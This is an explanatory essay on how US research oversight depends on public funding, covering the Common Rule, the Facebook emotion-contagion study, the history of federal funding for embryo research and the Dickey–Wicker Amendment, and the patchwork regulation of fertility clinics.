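# What happens to oversight when frontier research moves outside public funding

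## How public money carries oversight, and where its reach ends

Much of the oversight of scientific research in the United States is a condition of public funding. A scientist with a federal grant must have the plan judged by outside experts and the risks examined by a committee, and must report on progress and accidents. A scientist who does the same experiment with a company's or donor's money may have no such obligations to anyone outside their own organization.

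For a long time the difference mattered little in practice. Federal money had seeded most American breakthroughs, as Mother Jones' *Regulating the Researchers* noted in 1998, and people assumed that restricting the funds meant restricting the research. That assumption failed in human embryo research and genetic engineering, where private money could keep the work going. The difference matters again in artificial intelligence (AI), where private companies do most of the frontier research.

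An oversight gap exists where a kind of research is reviewed when the public funds it, but no outside body has to review it when someone else does. Accountability is broader than review and means that outsiders can see what researchers do, judge it against a standard, and impose a consequence.

### What comes with a grant

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, asks other scientists to assess a proposal before funding it. In the late 1990s it turned down about 70 percent of proposals, according to Mother Jones. Reviewers mostly judge scientific merit, but when research involves people, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also requires the funding agency to weigh the risks to them, the protections against those risks and the value of the knowledge to be gained. It is uncertain how much the reviewers' verdict will count in future. Vergano (2026)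 reported in *Proposed White House regulations could kill 5,000 clinical trials, analysis finds* that the Trump administration was considering rules to give political appointees the final say on grants.

The next check is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee inside the institution that reads the plan for a study on people and can demand changes or refuse it. A biosafety committee reviews work with hazardous biological material in much the same way. A university or hospital promises, in a document called a Federalwide Assurance, that an IRB will review its federally funded studies on people. It submits the assurance to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), a small unit of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, a 2025 paper justifying changes to that document, reports 12,533 active assurances.

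Once the work has begun, the institution has to tell OHRP about unexpected problems that put people at risk, serious or continuing breaches of the rules, and any study whose approval the board suspends or ends (Kelly, 2024, *Reporting to OHRP*). NIH grantees also file progress reports, and the government attaches unrelated conditions to its funding, such as a certification about foreign talent-recruitment programmes (University of Pittsburgh, 2026, *NIH Updates on Commons Forms and MFTRP Certifications*). Researchers normally publish the work afterwards, which exposes it to criticism from people who had no part in approving it.

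Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Early termination of research support* (2003), an agency head may stop or suspend funding when an institution has "materially failed to comply". Federal officials have gone further and withdrawn a whole institution's authority to do research on people. Black's *Research and Human Subjects* recounts that they did this temporarily around 2000 to Duke University Medical Center, Virginia Commonwealth University and the University of Alabama at Birmingham, among others. This sanction affects everyone at the institution who does such research, careful or careless, so the institution has good reason to watch its own staff. It does not apply to a body that takes no federal money.

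### Conditions, general laws and riders

Funding conditions are rules that bind a researcher or institution only because it accepts public money. The standard example is the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects. A law of general application binds everyone who does a given activity, whoever pays for it. For example, a company testing a new drug on people must follow federal drug regulations even if no public money is involved.

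An appropriations rider is a clause in a spending law that forbids using the money for a stated purpose, and it lapses unless Congress renews it. The Dickey–Wicker Amendment, renewed yearly since 1996, bars the use of HHS money to create or destroy human embryos in research.

A rider withdraws public money from an activity without banning it. The conditions attached to that money no longer apply, so a scientist who finds a private backer can continue with less supervision than before. This is why critics of such riders, according to Mother Jones, said that Congress had ceded oversight to private entities.

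### Tuskegee and the Common Rule

The Common Rule grew out of a scandal in the government's own research. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began a study of how untreated syphilis develops. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, published by the CDC, the researchers enrolled 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. They did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and offered them free meals, medical exams and burial insurance. Penicillin had become the treatment of choice for syphilis by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men.

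The study went on until 1972, when the Associated Press published a story about it. A government advisory panel found the study "ethically unjustified" and in October advised stopping it. Officials announced its end a month later. The men and their families sued and won a $10 million settlement in 1974. That year Congress also created a national commission to work out what researchers owe their subjects. The commission's principles, published in 1979 as the Belmont Report, underlie the Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1991. A revised version took effect in 2018.

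Public money paid for the Tuskegee study and public employees ran it for forty years, so public funding alone did not protect its subjects. The reforms after 1972 attached an enforceable condition to the money. Public funding can also come without such a condition, or with one that is weak or badly enforced.

Enforcement is currently thin. In 2021 OHRP received a report that a participant in a study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Its investigators found failures in how the institute's ethics board reviewed research generally. The case appears to have taken up 60 to 70 percent of one person's working time at the office, based on the former compliance director's account in a news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. PureSource News, summarising the same story, reported that OHRP halted all HHS-funded clinical research at the institute until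 October 2024. It also reported that the office has since shrunk to ten employees, compared with the 42 or more that advisers recommended at its founding, and has not made an on-site visit required by its agreement with the institute. An HHS spokeswoman said the office remains "fully engaged and capable". The government has also disbanded the expert committee that advised it on protecting research subjects, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted.

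Another weakness of tying protection to a grant is that the grant can end for reasons unrelated to the people in the study. In *Cuts That Will Never Heal*, Simon (2026) argues that NIH's 2025 cuts exposed how little protection clinical trial participants have when the government ends funding for policy reasons.

### One experiment, four payers

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an intervention changes people's mood. The researcher's obligations to the participants depend to a surprising degree on who funds the study.

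The Common Rule applies to research funded by a federal grant. Its scope clause, which each participating agency repeats in its own regulations, covers research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal agency that has adopted the policy. The Social Security Administration's copy is titled *To what does this policy apply?* A review board examines the research plan, participants normally give informed consent, and the Office for Human Research Protections can investigate if the money comes from the Department of Health and Human Services.

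If a private foundation pays for the same study at the same university, a board will probably still review the plan, because most universities apply the Common Rule to all their research as internal policy. But people outside the university may not be able to check the board's work. Until recently, a university could "check the box" on its assurance, volunteering to put all its non-exempt research on people under the Common Rule regardless of who funded it. OHRP could then investigate privately funded studies too. Kelly wrote that institutions were often surprised to learn this.

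That option no longer exists. OHRP announced in the preamble to the revised Common Rule that it intended to drop it, and scheduled the change for March 2026. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) describes the new form as a way to reduce unnecessary burden. That form, OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, applies only to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. Universities may keep their internal policies, but OHRP says privately funded work done under them "will not be subject to OHRP oversight". A university's review board can still oversee this work, but OHRP can no longer investigate it from outside. That is a real loss of accountability, though the option was never a strong guarantee because a university could always uncheck the box.

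A drug company testing a new antidepressant must follow the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) own regulations on consent and review boards, regardless of who funds the research. These regulations bind the company because of what it is testing.

Facebook's experiment on 689,003 of its users is a well-documented case of a company testing a website. Adam Kramer of Facebook published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University when the study took place. The following month the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, attached a caution to the paper in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

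The experiment ran for one week in January 2012. Software sorted posts as positive or negative by looking for emotional words. It then held back positive posts from some users' News Feeds, the stream of friends' posts they see when they open the site, and negative posts from others'. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user. For control groups, the software held back a similar share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand themselves, and slightly more negative ones. Holding back negative posts had the opposite effect. The changes were tiny, and the dispute that followed was mostly about consent.

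Facebook did not ask users for consent to the experiment. The paper treated their acceptance of the company's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts on opening an account, as informed consent. Cornell's review board had decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. PNAS requires its authors to follow the Common Rule, but Verma explained that Facebook, as a private company, was "under no obligation to conform" to it when collecting the data. He did not retract the paper, but he called it a matter of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

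Cornell's reasoning is open to challenge, because the paper credits all three authors with designing the research and writing it up, and only Kramer with performing it. James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, two law professors at the University of Maryland, complained to OHRP that the board had been wrong to treat the study as Facebook's independent work. Grimmelmann then learned, as he reported in The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014), that Cornell had unchecked the box, meaning that its promise to the government to follow the Common Rule covered only federally funded research. That undercut OHRP's jurisdiction even if the professors were right about the board. They also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, arguing that experiments on consumers without consent can be an unfair or deceptive trade practice under a law that applies to businesses generally,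 whether or not they receive grants.

### States that extend the rule

The Common Rule leaves stricter state laws in force, and some states have passed them. A 2002 Maryland law requires "all research using a human subject" to follow the federal regulations (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*). The Maryland Attorney General (2002), reviewing the bill for the governor, said that it filled a regulatory gap, and cited a national bioethics commission's finding that an unknown amount of privately funded research was "completely unregulated under the federal system". The law also lets anyone read a review board's minutes, with confidential parts removed, and lets the attorney general go to court to stop unlawful research.

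Maryland's law was written to fill a federal gap, but it still exempts the categories of research that the federal rules exempt. According to Justia's *Maryland Health*, the attorney general also may not sue where a federal agency has decided that an investigation is not warranted. Virginia's protections depend on federal policy too. A member of the public warned OHRP that removing the checkbox would affect which research those protections cover, and the office replied that it had delayed the change so that institutions could raise the matter with their legislatures.

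Grimmelmann invoked the Maryland law to request review board minutes from Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, which had run experiments on its own users. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not answer, which he took as an admission that they had no boards. CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* reported that the state's attorney general had promised to look into the matter. Facebook maintained that neither the Common Rule nor Maryland law applied to research "conducted under these circumstances".

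Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that Grimmelmann's reading would put very basic experiments and product changes across industries at risk of breaking the law. The worry is reasonable, since websites routinely test new layouts on their users. But Maryland borrows the federal definition of research, which covers systematic work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and much product testing has no such aim. The Facebook study, published in a scientific journal as evidence about human emotion, plainly had that aim. An awkward effect of the definition is that a company that runs the same test and keeps the results to itself has a better argument for escaping the rule than one that publishes.

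### Four questions for each case

Whether the research concerns embryos, pathogens or AI models, the same four questions show how much accountability remains when private money pays for it.

- Whom does the rule cover, and does that depend on who pays?
- What can outsiders see? Maryland residents can ask for a board's minutes, while Facebook's users could read about their experiment in a journal nearly two and a half years after it ended.
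- What standard applies? A participant's informed consent is one standard, and a click on a data policy is another.
- What follows a breach? It may be a frozen grant, a court order, or a note from an editor.

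## How federal money for US embryo research ended

Federal money for research on human embryos had nearly stopped twenty years before Congress banned it with the Dickey–Wicker Amendment. A regulation required a committee's advice on every grant for such research, and the committee did not exist for most of those years.

Embryo research grew out of in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors combine eggs and sperm in a laboratory and can transfer the resulting embryo to a woman's womb. Scientists also study embryos they never intend to transfer, for instance to learn what causes infertility or how chromosomal abnormalities arise. Much of this work destroys the embryo, so people who believe human life deserves full protection from the moment of fertilization oppose it.

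### The 1975 rule

The Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which later became HHS, began drafting rules for IVF research in 1973. According to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), the first draft set specific conditions, such as enough animal studies to show that the technique was safe before anyone transferred an embryo to a woman. The final rule of August 1975 required only that an ethics board review any proposal involving human IVF and advise whether it was ethically acceptable before HEW could fund it. Officials paid IVF little attention because the public debate was about fetal research and a successful IVF pregnancy seemed a long way off.

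HEW took another two years to appoint the board. In the meantime no proposal could get the required review, and the board later called the result a "de facto moratorium". Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported in 1979 that without federal money, experimentation had "virtually ceased". Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England in 1978, and the magazine said she could not have been born in the United States.

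### Soupart's proposal

Pierre Soupart of Vanderbilt University was one of the few Americans working on human IVF. HEW's Ethics Advisory Board counted eight scientific reports of successful human IVF since 1970, and the only American one was by Soupart and a colleague, in 1974. In 1977 he asked NIH to fund research on human embryos that would help develop the technique. NIH's scientific reviewers approved the proposal and HEW sent it to the board, then new, which agreed in May 1978 to consider it. Brown's birth that summer made IVF a national issue, and in September the HEW secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the board to examine the ethics of IVF and embryo transfer as a whole.

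The board had thirteen members, eleven men and two women, one of them recalled in Murray's *In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*. Most were doctors or lawyers, but they also included a philosopher, a professor of Christian ethics and a department store executive. They held eleven public hearings around the country and received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions. Some witnesses opposed any compromise. In testimony now online as Ramsey's *On In Vitro Fertilization* (2021), the theologian Paul Ramsey argued that public policy should never allow IVF, partly because the country was already deeply divided over abortion and taxpayer funding for it.

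On May 4, 1979 the board unanimously found the research "acceptable from an ethical standpoint". It chose a weak sense of the phrase, meaning that the research was defensible but still open to legitimate dispute. The board held that the embryo deserved "profound respect" but not necessarily the full rights of a person. Unanimity mattered to the chairman, James Gaither. *Politics and Policies Guiding Human Embryo Research in the United States* (Matthews and Yang, 2019) quotes his view that "an ethical finding by narrow majority was not an ethical finding at all".

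The board attached conditions to its approval:

- Researchers must follow the federal rules on human subjects.
- The work must aim mainly to establish whether embryo transfer is safe and effective, and seek information that researchers cannot reasonably get in another way.
- The people who provide eggs and sperm must know what the research is for and specifically consent to it.
- Nobody may keep an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilization.
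- The public must hear of any evidence that IVF carries a higher risk of abnormal offspring than natural reproduction.
- If researchers transfer embryos, the eggs and sperm must come from married couples.

The board meant these conditions to guide privately funded work too, and addressed them to the institutional review boards that would judge it. It found that federal support would be ethically acceptable, but declined to say whether the government should provide any. It noted that private clinics might soon offer IVF, and that federal involvement could encourage well-designed studies and help prevent abuse. The board recommended sending Soupart's application back to NIH, which would check it against the new conditions.

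### Where the 14-day limit came from

The 14-day limit is the best-known part of the 1979 report, but the board gave very little justification for it, describing day 14 only as the stage at which an embryo has normally finished implanting in the womb.

Later advocates of the 14-day limit gave fuller reasons for it. At about 14 days, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, the first visible sign of the body's organization. This is also about the last point at which an embryo can split into twins, so some people regard it as the beginning of an individual. A British committee adopted the same limit in 1984 and justified it in more detail.

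LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who helped prepare the 1979 report, believed that the board picked 14 days partly because nobody could then keep a human embryo alive nearly that long. This is plausible, since the board's own notes record that no one had reported growing a human embryo past the blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells that forms in the first week. The limit therefore ruled out nothing researchers could then do, which must have made it easier for the board to agree unanimously.

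The 14-day limit began to matter in practice in 2016, when one team in the United States and another in Britain reported growing embryos almost to that point before stopping. The American team was following professional norms, because no federal statute contains the limit and HEW never turned the board's conditions into regulations.

### How an empty board worked as a ban

President Carter dismissed Califano in 1979, and his successor, Patricia Harris, did not adopt the board's recommendations. According to Matthews and Yang, the administration prioritized finishing its general regulations on human subjects before Ronald Reagan took office.

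Meanwhile Congress had created a presidential commission to study ethical problems in medicine, and the board's budget went to the commission. Staff in Congress and at HEW apparently did not realize that the two bodies had different jobs. Both could study a question and write a report, but only the board could review a grant application for IVF research. The board's office closed in May 1980. Boonstra notes in *Human Embryo and Fetal Research* that the board had not approved any applications.

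The 1975 rule still barred NIH from funding a proposal until the board had given its advice, even if NIH's reviewers rated the proposal highly. With no board in place, NIH could not fund any of these proposals. The general approval of 1979 did not help, because the rule required a review of each application.

Leaving the board empty therefore had the same effect on grants as a prohibition, and it was politically much easier because nobody had to propose or defend it. An administration that disliked embryo research could simply make no appointments, while people who wanted the research had to persuade a health secretary to revive the board or Congress to change the law. Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician who reviewed the episode in 1997 for a later ethics commission, wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that people often called it a de facto moratorium, "but it was a ban". A moratorium is a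 pause while someone decides what to do, and after 1980 nobody was responsible for deciding.

The ban may not have covered all embryo research. It applied to fertilization in the laboratory, while the separate federal rules on fetuses applied only from implantation. Cook-Deegan thought a scientist could have argued for federal money to study an early embryo that someone else had created with private funds, but nobody tested the argument.

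Private centres continued the research, paying for it with patients' fees and donations, but without much of the basic science that NIH normally supports. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, later set up a study of the field amid concern that, because of the lack of federal funding, clinical IVF had reached the limits of the science behind it.

### Attempts to restore the money

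In May 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the moratorium had deprived the government of its "most direct line of authority" over embryo research and infertility treatment. Gary Ellis, who directed the study, told Congress that the board's absence had denied infertile couples "the ultimate consumer protection". That was probably an overstatement, because a revived board would have had power only over applicants for federal money, and clinics that didn't want the money could have ignored it. But federally funded studies could have shown which techniques were safe, and federal standards could have given private clinics an example to follow.

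HHS responded to the pressure by publishing a new charter for the board on September 12, 1988. The secretary, Otis Bowen, intended to sign it but left office first, and the plan lapsed under President George H. W. Bush. Both Reagan and Bush had campaigned as opponents of abortion, and embryo research had become part of the abortion fight. *Society's Choices* (1995), a National Academies study of how the country handles such questions, blamed a "growing paralysis" in federal bioethics on the two administrations' stance on abortion and the distrust between the two sides in Congress. A congressional ethics committee collapsed over the same dispute.

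Opponents of embryo research also criticized expert boards. One of them, a spokesperson for the US Catholic bishops, had testified before several boards. Writing for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, the spokesperson argued that the boards' moral premises conflicted with those of the administrations they advised. On this view, an administration had little reason to appoint a board that would probably recommend what it opposed.

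The Los Angeles Times' *Board to Monitor Fetal Research* reported in January 1991 that the country's main associations of obstetricians and fertility specialists were setting up their own advisory panel, citing the government's failure to regulate. In 1992 President Bush vetoed a bill that would have barred the health secretary from withholding money from approved research on ethical grounds unless an ethics board agreed.

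The NIH Revitalization Act, passed in June 1993 after Bill Clinton became president, abolished the requirement for an ethics board's approval, and NIH could fund IVF and embryo research for the first time since 1975. NIH moved slowly, and only began planning an advisory panel in September. In October, news that researchers at George Washington University had "cloned" a human embryo caused a public outcry, which gave NIH another reason for caution.

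### The 1994 panel and Clinton's refusal

NIH's Human Embryo Research Panel had nineteen members, including scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates. It met from February to October 1994 and received more than 30,000 pieces of correspondence, about fifteen times as many as the board had in the 1970s. Many members reportedly wanted to bring embryo research under NIH so that it could be subject to stricter guidelines and oversight.

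The panel concluded that an early embryo "warrants serious moral consideration" but does not have the same moral status as an infant or child. It recommended federal funding for a range of research, including work that destroys embryos. It generally kept the 14-day limit but left room for some studies to run a few days longer, until the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close.

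The panel's most contentious advice was that scientists should sometimes be allowed to create embryos purely for research. The panel argued that some important questions in reproductive medicine could be answered only by fertilizing eggs and studying what happened. The 1979 board had not distinguished between embryos created for research and those left over from fertility treatment.

On December 2, 1994, NIH's advisory committee endorsed the panel's report. Within hours Clinton announced that he did not believe federal funds should support "the creation of human embryos for research purposes", and ordered NIH not to pay for it. He did not comment on the other recommendations. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, accepted them and began preparing to fund research on leftover embryos.

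Many scientists were furious all the same. Hoke reported in *President's Action On Embryos Drawing Fire From Scientists* that they saw the order as an attempt to appease the new conservative majority in Congress. They also complained that infertile couples would keep paying, through clinic fees, for research that the public should have funded. R. Alta Charo, a law professor on the panel, thought the report would have been stronger if it had admitted that no government body can determine the moral status of an embryo.

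### What the Dickey–Wicker Amendment forbids

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and their budget fight with Clinton shut down much of the government in the winter of 1995–96. In January 1996, Congress passed a stopgap spending law with a short rider named after two Republican representatives, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. NIH had not yet funded any of the research that the panel recommended.

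Matthews and Yang write that the rider passed with little discussion because it was a small part of a bill that Congress badly needed. The debate over keeping it was more heated, and Cook-Deegan describes supporters invoking Nazi atrocities on the floor and opponents invoking the Flat Earth Society. An attempt to remove the rider failed in July 1996.

The current text is in NIH's *Notice of Legislative Mandates in Effect for FY 2026* (2026). It forbids using the money in the spending law for two things:

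- creating a human embryo for research purposes
- research in which an embryo is "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to" more risk than federal rules allow for a fetus in the womb.

The first prohibition resembles Clinton's order. The second goes much further, because it also rules out most research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, which Clinton had been willing to fund. It closes the possible loophole of the 1980s as well, since it no longer matters who created the embryo. The definition is broad and includes any "organism" produced by fertilization, cloning or other means from human eggs, sperm or ordinary body cells. (Government lawyers later decided that embryonic stem cells were not organisms, which opened a separate dispute.)

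The rider, which NIH's notice lists under the heading "Ban on Funding Human Embryo Research", bans only federal funding and does not make any research a crime. A company, charity or state government may pay for the same experiment, subject to state law, and California's stem cell agency has paid for embryo research.

Congress has renewed the rider every year with almost no change in wording. *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), from the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm, ERLC, listed it among the "key pro-life riders" in both the House and Senate bills. The latest full-year spending law, signed on February 3, 2026, contains it as Section 508 and covered the year to September 30. Congress then passed a stopgap to fund the government through December 11, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). Such measures normally carry over the previous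 year's conditions. The next full-year health bill was still at the committee stage in the Senate in mid-November, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

### Separate rooms and separate microscopes

The rider applies to any use of the money. Besides salaries and chemicals, a federal grant may pay for a microscope that a laboratory uses for years. It also contributes to overhead, the shared costs of running a university, such as maintaining buildings and buying expensive common equipment. Matthews and Yang explain that scientists may not use equipment or buildings supported by these funds for embryo research, even if a private donor covers every other cost.

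Suppose a biologist has an NIH grant to study mouse embryos and a foundation grant to study human ones. The two projects may need identical incubators. If the NIH grant paid for the first incubator, the biologist must buy a second for the human embryos and keep it in space that federal money does not support.

A private clinic with no federal grants does not have this problem. The rider therefore burdens universities, which already have review boards and other funding conditions, more than it burdens institutions with fewer of these checks.

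### Why NIH set no rules

NIH influences scientists mainly through the conditions on its grants, and it had no grants for embryo research to attach conditions to.

NIH could in principle still have published advice for privately funded researchers, but it has not. Matthews and Yang report that because NIH does not fund this work, it takes no part in discussions of its ethical oversight, sets no guidelines and reviews no protocols. They call the result a "noticeable void". Voluntary guidance might have had some influence, since most research organizations matched their policies to NIH's 2009 stem cell guidelines after it issued them.

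Federal regulations do not treat an embryo in a laboratory as a human subject, so the Common Rule does not limit how long scientists may grow one or what they may do to it. A university that applies the rule to all its research may still protect the people who donate eggs, sperm or embryos. Private sponsors and institutions can choose their own guidelines for embryo research, and some never publish their results, so outsiders may not learn which guidelines they chose.

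### The case for a compromise

The best argument for the rider is that it lets people who disagree about something fundamental live under the same government. Taxpayers who regard destroying an embryo as killing do not have to pay for it, while scientists and patients who disagree can proceed with other money. Matthews and Yang suggest that both parties have become comfortable with this arrangement, which would explain why it survived even when Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress. Cook-Deegan observed that Congress knew the research would continue privately when it imposed its funding bans.

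Neither side asked for this bargain, which has been stable mostly because neither could get what it wanted. In *Federally Funded 'Stem Cell' Research* (1999), Saul wrote that the lawmakers behind the rider opposed all research using human embryos, whatever its benefits. A large coalition of health and research organizations wanted the rider repealed. The Association of American Medical Colleges still favoured repeal, but one of its officials told Saul that the political environment forced it to concentrate on protecting federal money for stem cell research.

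Refusing federal funding also gives both opponents and supporters of embryo research less than it may seem to. It does not protect embryos in private laboratories, and it leaves supporters free to do the research privately but without the safeguards that federal funding would have brought. Boonstra reported critics' fears that clinics might exploit infertile couples, use embryos without consent or sell them for profit.

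These objections are about supervision, but the rider governs only federal funding. Congress could keep refusing to fund embryo research and still pass a law that covers everyone who does it, with a 14-day limit and a duty to report. Matthews and Yang attribute the lack of such a law to lawmakers' disagreement about the ethics of the research and its connection to abortion, the same disagreement that kept the Ethics Advisory Board empty.

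## What oversight US fertility clinics were left with

Congress has passed one national law specifically for fertility clinics. The Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act of 1992 makes clinics report their results but leaves them free to decide how to treat patients. Other rules cover parts of the work, such as screening egg donors for infections, and the profession sets most of the standards for treatment. These rules apply whether or not a clinic takes federal money.

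### Experiments as treatment

After federal funding stopped, patients' fees paid for much of the development of IVF, and it became hard to tell experiments from treatment. Suppose a clinic wants to try a new way of fertilizing eggs with patients for whom the usual method has failed and who will pay for another attempt. If the doctor's aim is to get the patient pregnant, the attempt usually counts as medical practice rather than research under the Common Rule, even if nobody has done it before. The rule would not normally apply to a clinic without federal funding anyway. The FDA reviews new drugs and many new devices, but generally not new techniques that doctors carry out with existing ones.

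A technique can spread quickly this way. In intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), a laboratory worker injects a single sperm into an egg. A team in Brussels reported the first pregnancies in 1992, and clinics around the world soon took it up because it let men with very few working sperm have children. Clinics then began using it for couples without that problem. Sheree Boulet and colleagues at the CDC reported in 2015 that American clinics used ICSI in about 36 percent of fresh IVF cycles in 1996 and 76 percent in 2012. They found it gave no better results than ordinary IVF.

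The speed benefited infertile men, but many other couples paid extra for a procedure that nobody had shown would help them. Boulet's team could discover this only because the 1992 Act required clinics to send records of their treatments to the CDC.

### What the 1992 Act requires

Congress passed the Act because patients could not tell whether clinics' advertised results were true. Barbara Collura, who heads the patient group RESOLVE, said in Central Florida Public Media's *Trump administration cuts team in charge of researching IVF* (2025) that patients could use the CDC's data to check a clinic's claims. A clinic might otherwise count positive pregnancy tests instead of births, or leave out patients whose treatment it had abandoned. According to the CDC's *Commonly Asked Questions*, the agency counts every cycle, or round of treatment, that a clinic starts. A clinic therefore cannot improve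 its rate by leaving out failed cycles.

The latest annual report covers 2021 and is the source of the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Regulation and Oversight* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. In 2021, 453 clinics reported about 414,000 cycles, which led to the birth of more than 97,000 babies, roughly 2.7 percent of those born in the country. Another 48 clinics, nearly one in ten, either sent no data or did not approve their data for publication.

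The CDC lists clinics that do not report as nonreporting, but the Act sets no fine, and they can go on treating patients. The Congressional Research Service notes that clinics have an incentive to report because it lets them show their success rates. That incentive is presumably weakest for the clinics with the worst results, the ones patients most need to know about.

The Act also required the government to design a certification programme for embryo laboratories that states could adopt, but barred it from using the programme to control how doctors practise. Two private bodies, the College of American Pathologists and the Joint Commission, now certify the laboratories, and the CDC's annual report shows which ones are accredited.

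### Rules for tissue, laboratories and doctors

Several other laws apply to clinics, each to a different part of the work. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's account.

| Part of the work | Who oversees it, and how | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs, sperm and embryos | The FDA requires registration and donor screening, and makes unannounced inspections | Whether a treatment works, because the rules aim to stop infections spreading |
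| Diagnostic tests, such as semen analysis | The federal Medicare agency enforces laboratory standards under a 1988 law known as CLIA | Fertilizing eggs, and growing or freezing embryos |
| Drugs and devices | The FDA reviews new products | Most decisions about how doctors use them |
| Doctors | State boards grant and revoke licences | Advance approval of particular techniques |

A laboratory that counts a man's sperm to find out why a couple is infertile must meet federal accuracy standards under CLIA. If it then uses the same sperm to fertilize an egg, CLIA does not cover that step, because fertilization is not a diagnostic test. A mistake during fertilization may matter far more to the patient than a mistake in the sperm count.

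States differ most in how they treat the embryo. Since 1986, Louisiana has given an embryo in a laboratory some of the legal standing of a person and forbidden anyone to destroy it intentionally. South Dakota makes it a crime to do research that destroys an embryo, regardless of who funds it. Many other states have no comparable law. Some states add their own requirements for sperm banks and other tissue banks.

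Two professional societies cover much of what these laws leave out. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) is the main society for people who work in the field, and the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART) is made up of clinics. They publish guidelines on matters such as laboratory staffing, egg donation and how many embryos a doctor should transfer at once. This is self-regulation, and the main penalty the societies can impose is expulsion.

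### Fewer twins and triplets

Multiple births are a good test of the guidelines because the harm is easy to measure. IVF doctors used to transfer several embryos at a time because each had a low chance of implanting and a failed cycle could cost the patient thousands of dollars. When more than one implanted, the patient had twins or triplets, who are more likely to be born early and underweight. Publishing success rates may have made this worse, since transferring more embryos was an easy way for a clinic to raise its rate.

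In 1998 ASRM first set limits on how many embryos doctors should transfer, and it later tightened them several times. By 2017 it was urging doctors to transfer a single embryo to most patients under 35, and to patients of any age when a test had found the embryo's chromosomes normal.

The change was slow. In 2018, assisted reproduction still accounted for 12.5 percent of US multiple births, though only about 2 percent of babies, according to HealthDay's *ART contributed to 12.5% of multiple births in US in 2018* (2022). Among SART's member clinics, the share of babies born through assisted reproduction who were single births rose from 80 percent in 2015 to almost 96 percent in 2022, Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) reported. Between 2021 and 2022, the rate of multiple births at these clinics fell from 5 to 4 percent, while the share of cycles in which doctors transferred one embryo rose from 70.7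 to 73.9 percent.

Part of the improvement came from better technology. Clinics became much better at freezing embryos, so a patient could have one transferred and keep the rest for later. They also learned to grow embryos for five or six days, which makes it easier to choose a promising one. Still, the profession greatly changed how many embryos its members transferred, a number Congress had not limited.

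The guidelines were less effective against a doctor who ignored them. In January 2009 Nadya Suleman gave birth to octuplets in California after her doctor, Michael Kamrava, transferred twelve embryos. ASRM recommended no more than two for a woman her age. The society expelled him, but he could still practise without being a member until the state medical board revoked his licence in 2011.

### How the FDA stopped cytoplasmic transfer

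In the late 1990s doctors at Saint Barnabas Medical Center in New Jersey tried to help women whose embryos repeatedly failed to develop. They took some cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus of a cell, from a donor's egg and injected it into the patient's egg along with a sperm. The first baby was born in 1997, and about thirty followed worldwide over the next few years.

Cytoplasm contains mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA. In 2001 the New Jersey team reported that two of the children had mitochondrial DNA from the donor as well as from their mother. A girl born this way could pass the donor's DNA on to her own children. The team described the result as the first human germline genetic modification to produce normal, healthy children. ("Germline" means that later generations can inherit the change.)

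In July 2001 the FDA told clinics by letter that it had authority over the technique, which moved genetic material by means other than the union of egg and sperm. To continue, they would have to file an investigational new drug application, which companies submit before testing a new drug on people. The American clinics stopped using the technique. An application must include animal data, manufacturing controls and a formal trial plan, which drug companies expect to provide but fertility clinics are rarely equipped to produce.

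This intervention relied on a law that applied regardless of funding, so private funding did not exempt the clinics. But it came four years after the first birth, and the published reports had done much to alert the agency. It also ended the treatment without establishing whether the treatment was safe. A 2016 questionnaire study found that the New Jersey children, by then teenagers, were generally healthy, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

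### The 2018 tank failures

Over one weekend in March 2018, storage tanks failed at a University Hospitals clinic near Cleveland and at the unconnected Pacific Fertility Center in San Francisco. Thousands of frozen eggs and embryos thawed or were at risk of damage. In Cleveland, someone had switched off a remote alarm meant to alert staff when the temperature rose. CLIA's standards did not cover either tank, because freezing embryos is not a diagnostic test, and patients turned to the courts.

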